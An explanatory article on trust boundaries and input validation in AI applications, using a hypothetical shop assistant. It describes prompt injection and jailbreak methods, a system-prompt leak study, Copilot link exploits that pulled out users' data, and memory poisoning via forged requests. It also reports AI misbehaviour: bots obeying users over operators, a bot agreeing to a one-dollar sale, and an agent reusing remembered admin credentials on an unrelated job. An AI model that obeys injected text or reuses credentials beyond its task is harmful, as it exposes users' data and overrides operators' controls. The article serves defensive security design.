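# Trust boundaries and input validation in AI systems exposed to external users

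## How an AI application handles what a user types

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation of it. Organisations build these models into customer service desks, search boxes and booking systems, where anyone with a browser can type to them. They also connect the models to databases, documents and tools. An application's operator is the organisation that builds or runs it. An external user is anyone outside the operator who can send the application input, with or without an account.

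Computer security practitioners have long handled input from strangers by putting checks at trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Input from outside counts as untrusted, which means only that the system must check it before relying on it, whoever sent it. For AI applications, this raises the questions of whether a customer's message should still count as untrusted after the customer has logged in, and what a check can consist of when the input is ordinary prose.

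### One message through a shop assistant

A hypothetical online shop has a chat window on its website, connected to an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer named Dana wants to tell the assistant that order 4417 never arrived and ask for a refund.

Dana first logs in by entering her email address and password in a form. The shop's server compares them with its records and sends her browser a session cookie, a random string that the browser sends back with every later request. The server uses the cookie to identify which account a request comes from.

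Her message then goes to the server, which does not pass it to the model alone. The server assembles a longer text, in roughly this order:

1. the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (discuss only the shop's business, refund only parcels that the carrier reports lost);
2. descriptions of the tools that the model can call;
3. the earlier messages in the conversation;
4. help pages that a search component has picked out as relevant;
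5. Dana's new message.

A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. This includes the tool descriptions, which go into the system message and count against the model's length limit, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. The help pages come from a retriever. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that use tools, describes retrieval as a search for the stored passages closest to the query in a numerical representation of meaning.

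Developers write a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label such as system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template flattens this list into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and adds special marker tokens to show where each role's text begins or ends. The model receives only this sequence. The markers are conventions that vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were developed from the same base model, use different ones, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. Only these markers, which the model learned to recognise in training, separate the shop's instructions from Dana's sentence.

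The model can now reply in prose or produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it requests the order lookup with the number 4417. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The shop's application reads the arguments, queries the database, and sends the model a second request containing the whole conversation so far and the result. In Anthropic's interface, the result is in a block marked as a tool result, inside a message with the user role, so the database's answer has the same role label as Dana's words. The application repeats these steps until the model returns something other than a tool call.

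If the lookup shows a lost parcel, the model produces a second call, this time to the refund tool. OpenAI lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. It advises that if the application already knows the order number, for instance from a menu the customer clicked, the refund tool should take no order number from the model, and the code should fill it in. The guide offers this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because nothing written in the chat can then change which order the shop refunds.

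Finally, the model generates a message that the money is on its way, and the server sends it to Dana's browser, which displays it on the page. The database and the browser page are both sinks, components where input takes effect.

### Where the boundaries run

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed trustworthy on the other. The purpose of validation is to let data cross that line. The weakness occurs when a program mixes both kinds of data in one data structure. In the entry's example, a web application copies a username from a request into the session record before checking whether the user has logged in. Programmers who later read the session record will tend to assume that its contents have been checked.

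The shop assistant has at least four trust boundaries. Dana's request crosses the first when it reaches the server, and text from every source crosses the second when it enters the context. The third lies between the model's output and the tools, and the reply crosses the fourth on its way into the browser. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat user input, outside content and tool output as untrusted. They would also have the operator treat the model's output as the work of an "untrusted code generator" and validate it before anything runs, because operators have to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Read literally, MITRE's description of the weakness also covers the context itself, which puts the operator's instructions and a stranger's text into one structure by design.

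### The vocabulary of checking

Authentication establishes which account a request comes from, and authorisation decides whether that account may do or see a particular thing. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. Y-Security's *Security Terminology Cheat Sheet*, a copy of a guide from the web security organisation OWASP, summarises the two as "Who are you?" and "Are you allowed to do this?" A shop's server authenticates a customer by checking the password from the login form against its record, and authorises a returns request by confirming that the order number on the form belongs to the account that submitted it.

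Input validation tests input against a rule and rejects what fails. MDN's *Input validation*, a reference page for web developers, shows two ways to check a field that should hold a number from 0 to 10. An allow-list accepts only numbers in that range, while a deny-list rejects numbers below 0 or above 10 and accepts everything else. The two checks give the same result for any number but differ when a user types a word. In JavaScript, which the example uses, comparing an ordinary word with a number returns false. The word therefore fails the allow-list's test for "at least 0", but passes the deny-list because it is neither below 0 nor above 10. MDN recommends allow-lists because they reject input the programmer did not anticipate, which is what an attacker looks for.

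A check must also examine input in the form the system will eventually use. The same file, web address or name can be written in many ways, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University defines canonicalisation as reducing input to its simplest equivalent form. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes what goes wrong when a system checks input before canonicalising it. For example, a download form might accept any file path that begins with the name of a safe folder. A user could submit a path that begins with that name and continues with the symbol for "up one level". The path would pass the check but lead outside the safe folder. If the system resolves the path before checking it, it rejects the same input.

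Sanitisation removes the dangerous parts of an input or makes them harmless. The surname O'Reilly, an example in MITRE's *CWE-116*, shows why a form may need this as well as validation. The name should pass any sensible validation test, but its apostrophe has a special function in SQL, the language of database queries. Deleting the apostrophe would reduce the danger but record the wrong name. Escaping it, which means marking it so that the database reads it as part of the text, avoids both problems.

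The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input*, a standard for the department's own software, tells developers to sanitise all input "no matter the source". MDN's web documentation is more guarded about validation. It calls general input validation a useful first line of defence against injection attacks, but not a complete defence or even the main one, because the right treatment depends on where the input will end up. For example, an apostrophe that could enable an injection attack elsewhere is harmless on a printed label.

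### Why the server repeats every check

A page in Dana's browser can and should run many of these checks, so that she learns about a mistyped address at once. Checks in the browser do not protect the shop, however, because anyone can edit the page, or skip the browser and send the server a hand-made request. O'Reilly's *Bypassing Client-Side Controls*, a chapter from a handbook on attacking web applications, states that the user "has full control over the client and the data it submits". The client is the program at the user's end, which here is the browser.

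MITRE's *CWE-602* gives an example of a server that relies on its client to enforce login. The server accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a postal address. The official client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, so the server changes the address for whatever username the command contains. An attacker who removes the login step from the client can change other people's addresses. To prevent this, the server must repeat every check that the client makes. The client's checks still help the operator detect tampering. If a request arrives that the official form could not have produced, such as one with a choice missing from the form's menu, the operator has good reason to suspect tampering.

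This rule applies whether or not the user has logged in. Dana still controls her browser after login. If the returns page keeps her order number in a hidden field, she can replace it with another customer's number, and only a check on the server will catch the change.

The rule is older than the web. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, sets out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles that Saltzer had published a year before the tutorial, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. Complete mediation, the principle closest to the web rule, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority and to reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by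 remembering the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed. Least privilege gives every program and user only the permissions needed for the job, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits the principle of fail-safe defaults, from which the allow-list derives, to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses access by default and uses rules to grant exceptions. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should get in, which people notice quickly, while a faulty rule that excludes tends to admit somebody who should not get in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

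Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer system is that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user". They describe an airline whose reservation agents may cancel bookings for passengers they can name but may not print the full passenger list. Dana is in much the same position, since she may see order 4417 but not the rest of the order book. Under complete mediation, the refund tool would check ownership on every call, even one made seconds after an identical call. Least privilege would let the assistant's database account read orders but not edit prices. An assistant that instead uses the shop's full permissions for whoever is chatting can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a person that the person isn't allowed to do.

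### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An attack on an AI application can consist entirely of plain sentences. In a direct prompt injection, a user's message tries to override the operator's instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) gives a harmless example in which the system prompt tells a model to summarise a book, but the user asks for a red berries cheesecake recipe. The injection succeeds if the model writes the recipe. The paper also describes a 2023 case in which someone told a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot to agree with anything the customer said. The bot accepted one dollar for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer", and the vendor withdrew the bot.

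In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads while serving someone other than the content's author. Suppose a customer writes, in a review of a cake tin, that any AI reading the review should answer in rhyme. When another customer asks whether the tin can go in the dishwasher, the retriever fetches the review and the model answers in rhyme. Serpa and colleagues point out that the channel, not the wording, distinguishes indirect injection from direct. An instruction that a user disguises as a riddle and types into the chat window is still a direct injection.

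A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get content or help that the model's developer has trained it to refuse to everyone. For example, if a developer has trained a model never to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for a sailor's lines in a play. That request is a jailbreak because it gets around the developer's rule, even if the application's own instructions don't mention swearing.

Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Serpa and colleagues class it as one, but Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that they are different. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. His distinction is probably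 more useful to an operator. The shop did not train the model, but it chose what to put in the context and which tools to connect, and an injection can reach the refund tool. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The instructions in a system prompt offer little protection by themselves. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each of 363 catalogued models, with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to coax out the code and succeeded with 296 of them. Most of these models therefore followed a user's request over the operator's explicit instruction at least once. The figure does not measure how often a model would leak real data, because a single disclosure was enough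 to count and the code was a meaningless string.

The web security habits that carry over to an application like this one may differ at each boundary. A refund call reaches the shop's code as a tool name with labelled arguments, so the server can check it much as it checks a submitted form. Dana's complaint about her parcel is free text, so it is not obvious what an allow-list for it would contain, or what escaping it would mean when the model reads instructions and data in one sequence. The login form works exactly as it did before and identifies the account that sent a message, but what else the shop then knows about the message is still an open question.

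## What logging in proves about a user, and what it does not

Once Dana has logged in, the shop knows which account her requests come from. The argument for checking her messages anyway has five premises:

1. Authentication shows which account sent a request.
2. It does not show that the sender means well.
3. It does not show that the account has a right to what the request asks for.
4. It does not show that the request fits the purpose for which the operator built the application.
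5. A request that goes wrong in any of these ways can cause a loss to the operator or to somebody else.

If all five premises hold, the operator has reason to check input from logged-in users as well as from strangers. The last premise is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, because there is no point in looking for bad requests that could not harm anyone.

### The argument applied to the shop

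The server matches a cookie to an account, which does not prove who is typing. If Dana leaves her laptop open in a library, or reuses her password on a site that thieves later break into, somebody else can type under her name. Her session can also contain text she did not write.

Logging in does not prove that a user has good intentions. Suppose the carrier reports order 4417 lost, then finds the parcel and delivers it without correcting the record. Dana could still log in with the same password and ask for a refund in the same words she would have used if the parcel had never come. The shop's only defence against a false claim is evidence that Dana does not control, and here that evidence is the carrier's incorrect record.

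A user's rights are easier to check. If Dana asks about her neighbour's order, number 4471, her login doesn't prove that she may see it. The system can determine that with the same ownership check that a returns form needs.

Dana can also act within her rights and still ask for something the shop does not offer. Order 4417 is hers, but the shop's rule is not to refund an order if the carrier reports that it was delivered. She might also ask the assistant to plan her holiday at the shop's expense. A conventional returns form needs little protection against such requests, because it offers only the actions its programmers wrote. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, observe that earlier surveys of web security mostly assume that programs behave predictably and have clear trust boundaries. An assistant accepts any sentence, so the operator has to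 find another way to impose the limits that the form's layout provided.

The shop can therefore test ownership exactly. It can test purpose partly, because it can look up the carrier's status in a database but has to use judgement to assess the drift of a conversation. It can hardly test intent at all, but it can limit how much a dishonest request obtains, for example by capping the refunds one account receives in a month.

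### Four conditions for a secure action

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer definitions that make the argument more precise. They study agents, meaning language models that work through a task in steps by calling tools. In their view, no action is secure or insecure in itself. An instruction to delete a file may be a user's routine cleanup or an attack, and the words can be identical. The difference lies in the execution context, which has six parts:

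- the user's prompt (Dana's request for a refund);
- the trajectory, meaning the agent's actions so far and what came back from each (the order lookup and its result);
- the memory, which holds the system prompt, saved preferences and summaries of earlier conversations;
- the state of the environment (the shop's order and payment records);
- the set of sources that are authenticated at that moment;
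- the source permission graph.

A source is anything that produces information, such as a user, a tool, a file, a database or the agent itself. In the source permission graph, an arrow from one source to another means that the first may access or influence the second. The shop's graph would have an arrow from Dana to order 4417 but none to order 4471. Siu and colleagues describe the graph as ordinary access control adapted to agents. Logging in moves Dana from the unauthenticated set, which also contains web pages and outside files, to the authenticated one, but what she may reach still depends on the arrows.

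An action is secure in its context if it meets four conditions:

- Task alignment requires that the user's objective is one the agent may pursue at all, and that the steps so far serve it. A cooking assistant fails if the user asks it to order ingredients and it starts shopping for a frying pan.
- Action alignment requires that the next action serves the objective. The cooking assistant fails if it looks up the user's medical records when the user has only asked for recipe ideas.
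- Source authorisation requires that every input that acted as an instruction came from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation requires that information moves only along the arrows of the graph. The assistant fails if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another user.

Applying these conditions requires knowing which inputs the model treated as instructions, where each one came from, what the user wants, and whether the agent's steps serve that objective. No operator fully knows all of this. Siu and colleagues assume five ideal functions, which they call oracles, that return the right answers, but real systems can only approximate them. Finding out which text a model acted on is an open research problem, and a second model that judges whether an action serves a task may be unreliable when an attacker has shaped the text. The framework is best read as a specification of what checks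 would have to establish.

### Attacks from an authenticated account

Siu and colleagues define both direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as attacks by authenticated users. In their example of direct injection, an operator has told a customer service agent never to reveal how it calculates prices, and a logged-in customer tells the agent to disregard its instructions and explain the calculation. Source authorisation holds because the customer is authenticated, but task alignment fails because the agent's steps no longer serve the operator's objective of keeping the method confidential. The same question might be proper if an internal auditor asked it.

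Their example of jailbreaking is a logged-in researcher who asks a biology agent for help with a weapon. Source authorisation holds again, but task alignment fails earlier because the agent may not pursue that objective for anyone.

The table applies the four conditions to the shop. Every request listed comes from Dana's logged-in account, so source authorisation holds for all of them.

| Request | Condition that fails |
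|---|---|
| Refund order 4417, which the carrier lost | None |
| Refund order 4417, which arrived after the carrier recorded it as lost | None |
| Show the details of a neighbour's order | Data isolation |
| Disregard the shop's refund rule | Task alignment |
| Swear, when the model's developer has trained it never to | Task alignment |

Siu and colleagues have a separate condition for confused deputies, which would also catch the request for the neighbour's order. None of their conditions catches the false refund claim in the second row, because the objective is permitted, the refund serves it, Dana is authenticated and no information goes where it shouldn't. Siu and colleagues derived the four properties by sorting the attacks documented in 87 papers, and do not present them as complete. An ordinary lie to a shop is not an attack on the agent in their sense.

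### A clause that does no work

The paper combines the four conditions in one formula. Let T stand for task alignment, A for action alignment and D for data isolation, and let S mean that every instruction came from an authenticated source. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the formula is:

secure = T ∧ A ∧ (S ∨ A) ∧ D

The bracketed source clause permits an instruction from an unauthenticated source as long as the resulting action serves the task. For example, a user can point the agent to a recipe on a website and have it use the recipe's oven temperature. However, the formula also requires A on its own, and the bracket is true whenever A is true. The source clause therefore never affects the result, and the formula reduces to T ∧ A ∧ D.

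This conflicts with the paper's claim that all four properties are necessary, and with its example for source authorisation. In that example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the assistant pays with a particular card because a line on the recipe page tells it to. Siu and colleagues consider both the task and the action aligned, since paying by card is part of buying the ingredients. They count the purchase as a violation only because a website, not the user, chose the card. But under their formula, an aligned action satisfies the source clause, so the purchase is secure unless data isolation fails.

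There are at least two ways to repair this. The graph could have an arrow from recipe sites to the shopping basket but none to the choice of card, in which case data isolation would fail. Or the source clause could drop its exception for choices that only the user should make. Either way, somebody has to list those choices in advance. At the shop, they would probably include the card that receives a refund and the address for a replacement parcel.

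The slip affects the argument about login. In the formula as printed, it makes no difference whether the source of an instruction is authenticated, and Dana's identity matters only because it determines which arrows apply to her. The argument should not rely heavily on this, because a repaired formula would require an authenticated source for some choices. No such repair would make authentication sufficient, though, because the conditions are joined by "and" and an authenticated user would still have to meet the others.

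Another gap in the formula particularly affects direct injection. The formula compares the agent's steps with the objective in the user's prompt, whereas the paper's account of direct injection compares them with the operator's objective. Suppose a customer talks the shop assistant into writing a cheesecake recipe. The request is harmless, the agent's steps serve it, and no private data moves, so the result is secure under the formula. To catch this case, the formula would also have to require that the agent's steps serve the operator's purpose, which is the fourth premise of the informal argument.

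### Whom a logged-in user can harm

One objection to the fifth premise is that a logged-in user can harm only herself. This is nearly true for some applications, such as an assistant that rewrites pasted text, has no tools, keeps no memory between sessions, reads nobody else's data and shows its answer only to the person who asked. If she makes it ignore its instructions, she gets an odd rewrite. The operator pays for a little computing and may still care about jailbreaks, but a check for direct injection would not protect much.

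The objection fails once the application can access or affect something the user does not own. The shop assistant can read a database of every customer's orders, and it issues refunds with the shop's money. If it could send email, it could email strangers in the shop's name. Even text alone can cause problems if the operator may be held responsible for it, as the Chevrolet dealership's vendor found when its bot agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

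Memory is a less obvious way for one user's session to affect another's. Siu and colleagues describe a coding agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging a test system, keeps them in memory, and uses them four days later on an unrelated job in the live system. They point out that current benchmarks usually reset the agent's memory between tasks, so they would miss this problem. An operator who has seen good results on such a benchmark still doesn't know whether one customer's details can surface in another's chat.

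A rough test is to suppose the assistant does exactly what the user asks and see who bears any loss. If it is always the user, login plus ordinary account security may be enough.

Another objection is that although users can do harm, indirect injection is the greater risk. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page needs no account, and the victims are honest users whose own messages are harmless. This is probably right for an assistant that reads emails from strangers and has its owner's full permissions. But for a public chat window that is connected to a refund tool and reads only the shop's own pages, the customer is the more likely attacker. Which risk is greater depends on what the application reads and what it can do.

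Where indirect injection is worse, that is a reason to add checks on outside text while keeping the checks on users. Some checks cover both. The refund tool's check that an order belongs to the account works the same way whether Dana or a planted product review prompted the call. The objection is stronger against measures that examine only the user's wording, since an operator with a limited budget might do better to spend it elsewhere.

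### Authority to instruct and exemption from checks

A more practical worry is that treating customers as suspects makes a product useless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced that model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because they were stopping legitimate work. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of tests of how agents handle planted instructions. A detector that screened inputs for injected prompts lowered the attack success rate by 86% relative to no defence, but it also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

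But a user with authority to instruct the assistant can still be subject to checks. Dana should be able to ask for her last order, or for answers in Spanish, and get them without proving anything more. The system can still check that an order is hers before refunding it, and if it is, she will never notice the check. Checks that classify a message as an attack based on its wording are more of a problem, because they can flag honest customers by mistake. An ownership check doesn't have this problem as long as the records are right.

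The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers the authority half of this distinction. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises its guidance around five values, of which faithfulness to human intent comes first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict.

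Earlier documents give more detail on how much authority users have. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into certain categories that called for refusal or a safer, limited answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. For example, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, even though it avoids abuse by default, but it should not help a user make a bomb. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists the full ranking as platform, developer, user and guideline, followed by untrusted data, which the model ignores by default.

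That order has probably survived the revision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two latest versions line by line and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

These rules trust users by default, so the model should do what they ask unless something of higher rank forbids it. This is compatible with the security practice of treating user input as untrusted, because "untrusted" has two meanings. In the order of rank, it describes text with no authority to give instructions, while in web security it describes any input the system must check before relying on it. Dana's message has the authority to give instructions, but the system must still check it.

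The order of rank also has no separate level for users who have logged in. It determines whose instruction should prevail, not whether an account owns an order. Even a model that applied the rules perfectly could not tell from Dana's words that order 4417 was hers. Actual models also apply the rules imperfectly, as the secret-code test by Serpa and colleagues showed, and training models to rank instructions has its own limits.

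### When laboratories verify their users

The last objection is that people behave better once they have given their names and signed a contract. AI laboratories are now acting on a version of this idea in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the abilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. The company's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, including some by defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle behind the remedy, that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly but access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

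Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and it allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers similar tests on systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government.

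The proof required goes beyond a password. An individual must present a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login, among other things.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces how often some of OpenAI's general models refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red is open only to approved organisations. It also covers authorised attacks and gives access to models specialised for cybersecurity. Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and use a physical security key.

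These programmes partly support the objection, because identity can be evidence about intent. When a defender and a criminal would word a request identically, it may be the best evidence available. The second premise is therefore strongest for a simple login and weaker for a customer whose identity, employer and past work someone has examined. The programmes also complicate the framework of Siu and colleagues, who describe jailbreaks as requests for things an agent should refuse in every context, because in cybersecurity some of what an agent should refuse now depends on the account.

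Neither laboratory exempts its verified users from checks. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. It also requires members to let it retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. An earlier version of the help page, from October 2026, states that retention helps Anthropic "detect bad actors" within the programme. The same version explains that access through Amazon's Bedrock service is restricted because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time.

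OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an approved customer turns it on, and some safeguards remain even in the Red tier. Its two newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. The company released its most restricted model in November 2026 with measures to detect misuse and block high-risk activity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

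OpenAI uses contracts as a deterrent. Under the programme's terms, a customer must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims that arise from misuse of its approved credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. That gives a bank or a security firm a strong reason to supervise its staff. But the customer has to pay only after the misuse has done damage, and only if somebody notices it. The terms also do not deter a thief who uses stolen credentials, which is presumably one reason both companies require such strong login methods.

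A shop may not need controls as strict as the laboratories'. The laboratories are guarding against attacks on hospitals and power grids, which could justify checks on almost anyone, while the shop stands to lose the price of a parcel. But the shop also knows much less about Dana, who needed only an email address and a password to open her account, and it is unlikely to sue her over one refund. Its most realistic deterrent is to close the account, but an attacker can open another.

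The programmes also limit how far verification extends. OpenAI does not let customers use Daybreak in anything that serves the public and refers those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic first approves members for their own internal work and requires a separate application for each service they offer to others. In a managed service, the member's staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. A security firm that has passed every test can therefore use the less restricted model itself, but it cannot let its customers prompt that model through a chat window, even if they log in.

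## Text in a user's session that the user did not write

A session cookie identifies the account a message belongs to, but it does not show that Dana wrote the message or even sent it. She can paste in and send an email that the carrier wrote. A script on another website can also make her browser send a request that she neither wrote nor chose to send.

This matters for the source authorisation condition of Siu and colleagues, which requires every input that acts as an instruction to come from an authenticated source. If an operator treats everything in Dana's session as coming from Dana, the condition will always seem to hold, even when someone else wrote the instruction.

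Outside text can get into her session in at least seven ways. In each of them the login check works correctly.

| Channel | What authentication still establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | Which account sent the message | Who wrote the pasted part, and whether Dana read it |
| Uploaded file or image | Which account uploaded it | Who wrote the text in it, and whether Dana can see all of it |
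| Link that pre-fills a prompt | Which account was logged in when the link opened | Who wrote the prompt, and whether Dana meant to send it |
| Forged cross-site request | Which account's cookie the browser attached | Whether the request started on the shop's own page |
| Browser extension or page script | Which account is logged in on the page | Whether a person or a script typed the text or clicked the button |
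| Hijacked account | Which account the password or cookie belongs to | Whether the sender is Dana |
| Stored memory | Which account holds the entry | Who wrote the entry, and how it got there |

### Pasted text and uploaded files

Suppose Dana pastes an email from the carrier into the chat and asks what it means for her refund. The application puts the whole message between the markers for the user's turn, so the carrier's sentences get the same role label as her question. If the email contains an instruction, the model has to judge from the wording whether Dana is giving it or only quoting it.

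Uploads are a little easier to handle, because the application knows which part of the input is a file and can label it. But a file can contain text that Dana cannot see, such as white type on a white page, and the model may read it like any other text. A model that can examine photographs can also read words in them, such as those on a damaged parcel.

Microsoft (2026) lists ways that outsiders plant text in an assistant's memory, including through documents, emails, web pages and prompts that they trick people into pasting. Pasted prompts are hard to handle because the user often wants the assistant to follow them. Someone who copies a prompt for writing complaint letters from a forum wants the assistant to follow most of it, but may not have noticed an instruction in the middle to remember a particular law firm.

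The shop's page can record that Dana pasted the text, because pasting triggers an event in the browser. Dana has no reason to remove this check, since she is the potential victim, although browser checks are useless against a dishonest customer, who can remove them. The record would still not show which of the pasted instructions she wanted.

### Links that fill in the prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt in a web address. When somebody opens the link, the assistant's page copies the prompt into its input box. Microsoft gives examples of such links for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

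Some companies already use links to insert prompts into users' sessions with AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence the reader's assistant. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and were placed behind share links or buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A typical prompt asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It traced the practice to freely available tools advertised as a way to get websites cited in AI answers.

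The security company Varonis found more serious uses of such links in Microsoft's own assistants. Its *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link that made Copilot Personal, the consumer version, run a prompt "exactly as if the user had manually entered it". The user had to click only once, and the attacker could keep extracting personal data after the user closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data in web requests covered only the first request and not a repeat of it, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Microsoft had patched the flaw by late January 2026.

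Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, but a similar flaw did. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot's enterprise search page treated the search text in a link as instructions and carried them out with the employee's permissions, so the attack could reach her email, calendar and any shared files she could open. Two conventional web bugs then let the attacker collect the results. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it. Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it critical, although The Next Web reports that it scored 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

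Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw that let a link run a prompt in Copilot Personal without the user pressing Enter. An ordinary link only filled in the input box, but an undocumented setting in the address made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could then make Copilot search any service the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send the results to an attacker. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. United Nations University gives its CVSS score as 8.8.

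The obvious defence is to make the user submit a pre-filled prompt herself, but this only helps if she reads it first. Someone who has clicked a button marked "Summarize" expects a request for a summary, and may press Enter without noticing an added sentence about trusted sources. The server then receives the same text as if she had typed it.

The page can mark the message as one that came from a link, and the application could then refuse to issue refunds or write to memory based on that message alone. Varonis recommends that vendors treat pre-filled prompts as untrusted throughout the process, including in any follow-up requests. A shop that wants its emails to open the chat at the right topic may not need free text in its links. The link can carry one of a few fixed codes, such as "parcel missing", and the server can supply the wording.

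### Forged requests from another site

Cross-site request forgery, usually shortened to CSRF, is a web attack that needs no AI. Suppose the shop has an ordinary account page where customers can change their delivery address, and the server checks nothing but the cookie. The attack goes as follows:

1. Dana logs in, and her browser stores the shop's session cookie.
2. While she is still logged in, she opens a page that an attacker controls.
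3. That page contains a hidden form or script that makes her browser send the shop a request to change her address.
4. The browser automatically attaches the shop's cookie, because the request is going to the shop.
5. The server finds a valid session and changes the address.

The attacker never learns Dana's password or cookie. The server identifies her account correctly but wrongly treats the change as one she asked for.

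Web developers have three standard defences. An anti-forgery token is an unpredictable value that the server puts into its own pages and requires with any request that changes something. The attacker's page cannot read the shop's pages, so it cannot supply the value. In an origin check, the server reads a header that the browser adds to show which site a request came from, and rejects requests from other sites. A restrictive cookie setting stops the browser from attaching the cookie to requests from other sites. The shop should apply these defences to its chat and memory functions as well as its forms.

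All three help show that a request came from the shop's own page, but not that Dana caused it. A link that pre-fills and submits a prompt gets past them because it opens the genuine page, which then sends the prompt with the right token and origin.

### A forged entry in an assistant's memory

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe how an attacker could turn request forgery against the memory that some assistants keep between conversations:

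1. The victim is logged in to an AI assistant in her browser and opens a malicious page.
2. The page makes her browser send a request to the part of the assistant's server that accepts new memories.
3. The server does not check where the request came from, and stores the attacker's text as if she had approved it. In the example, the text gives the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as her institution's verified payment wallet.
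4. In a later session, she asks the assistant for payment instructions.
5. The application retrieves the false entry, and the model may give her the attacker's wallet as trusted information.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy with documented attacks. They did not observe it, and their experiments tested a different attack.

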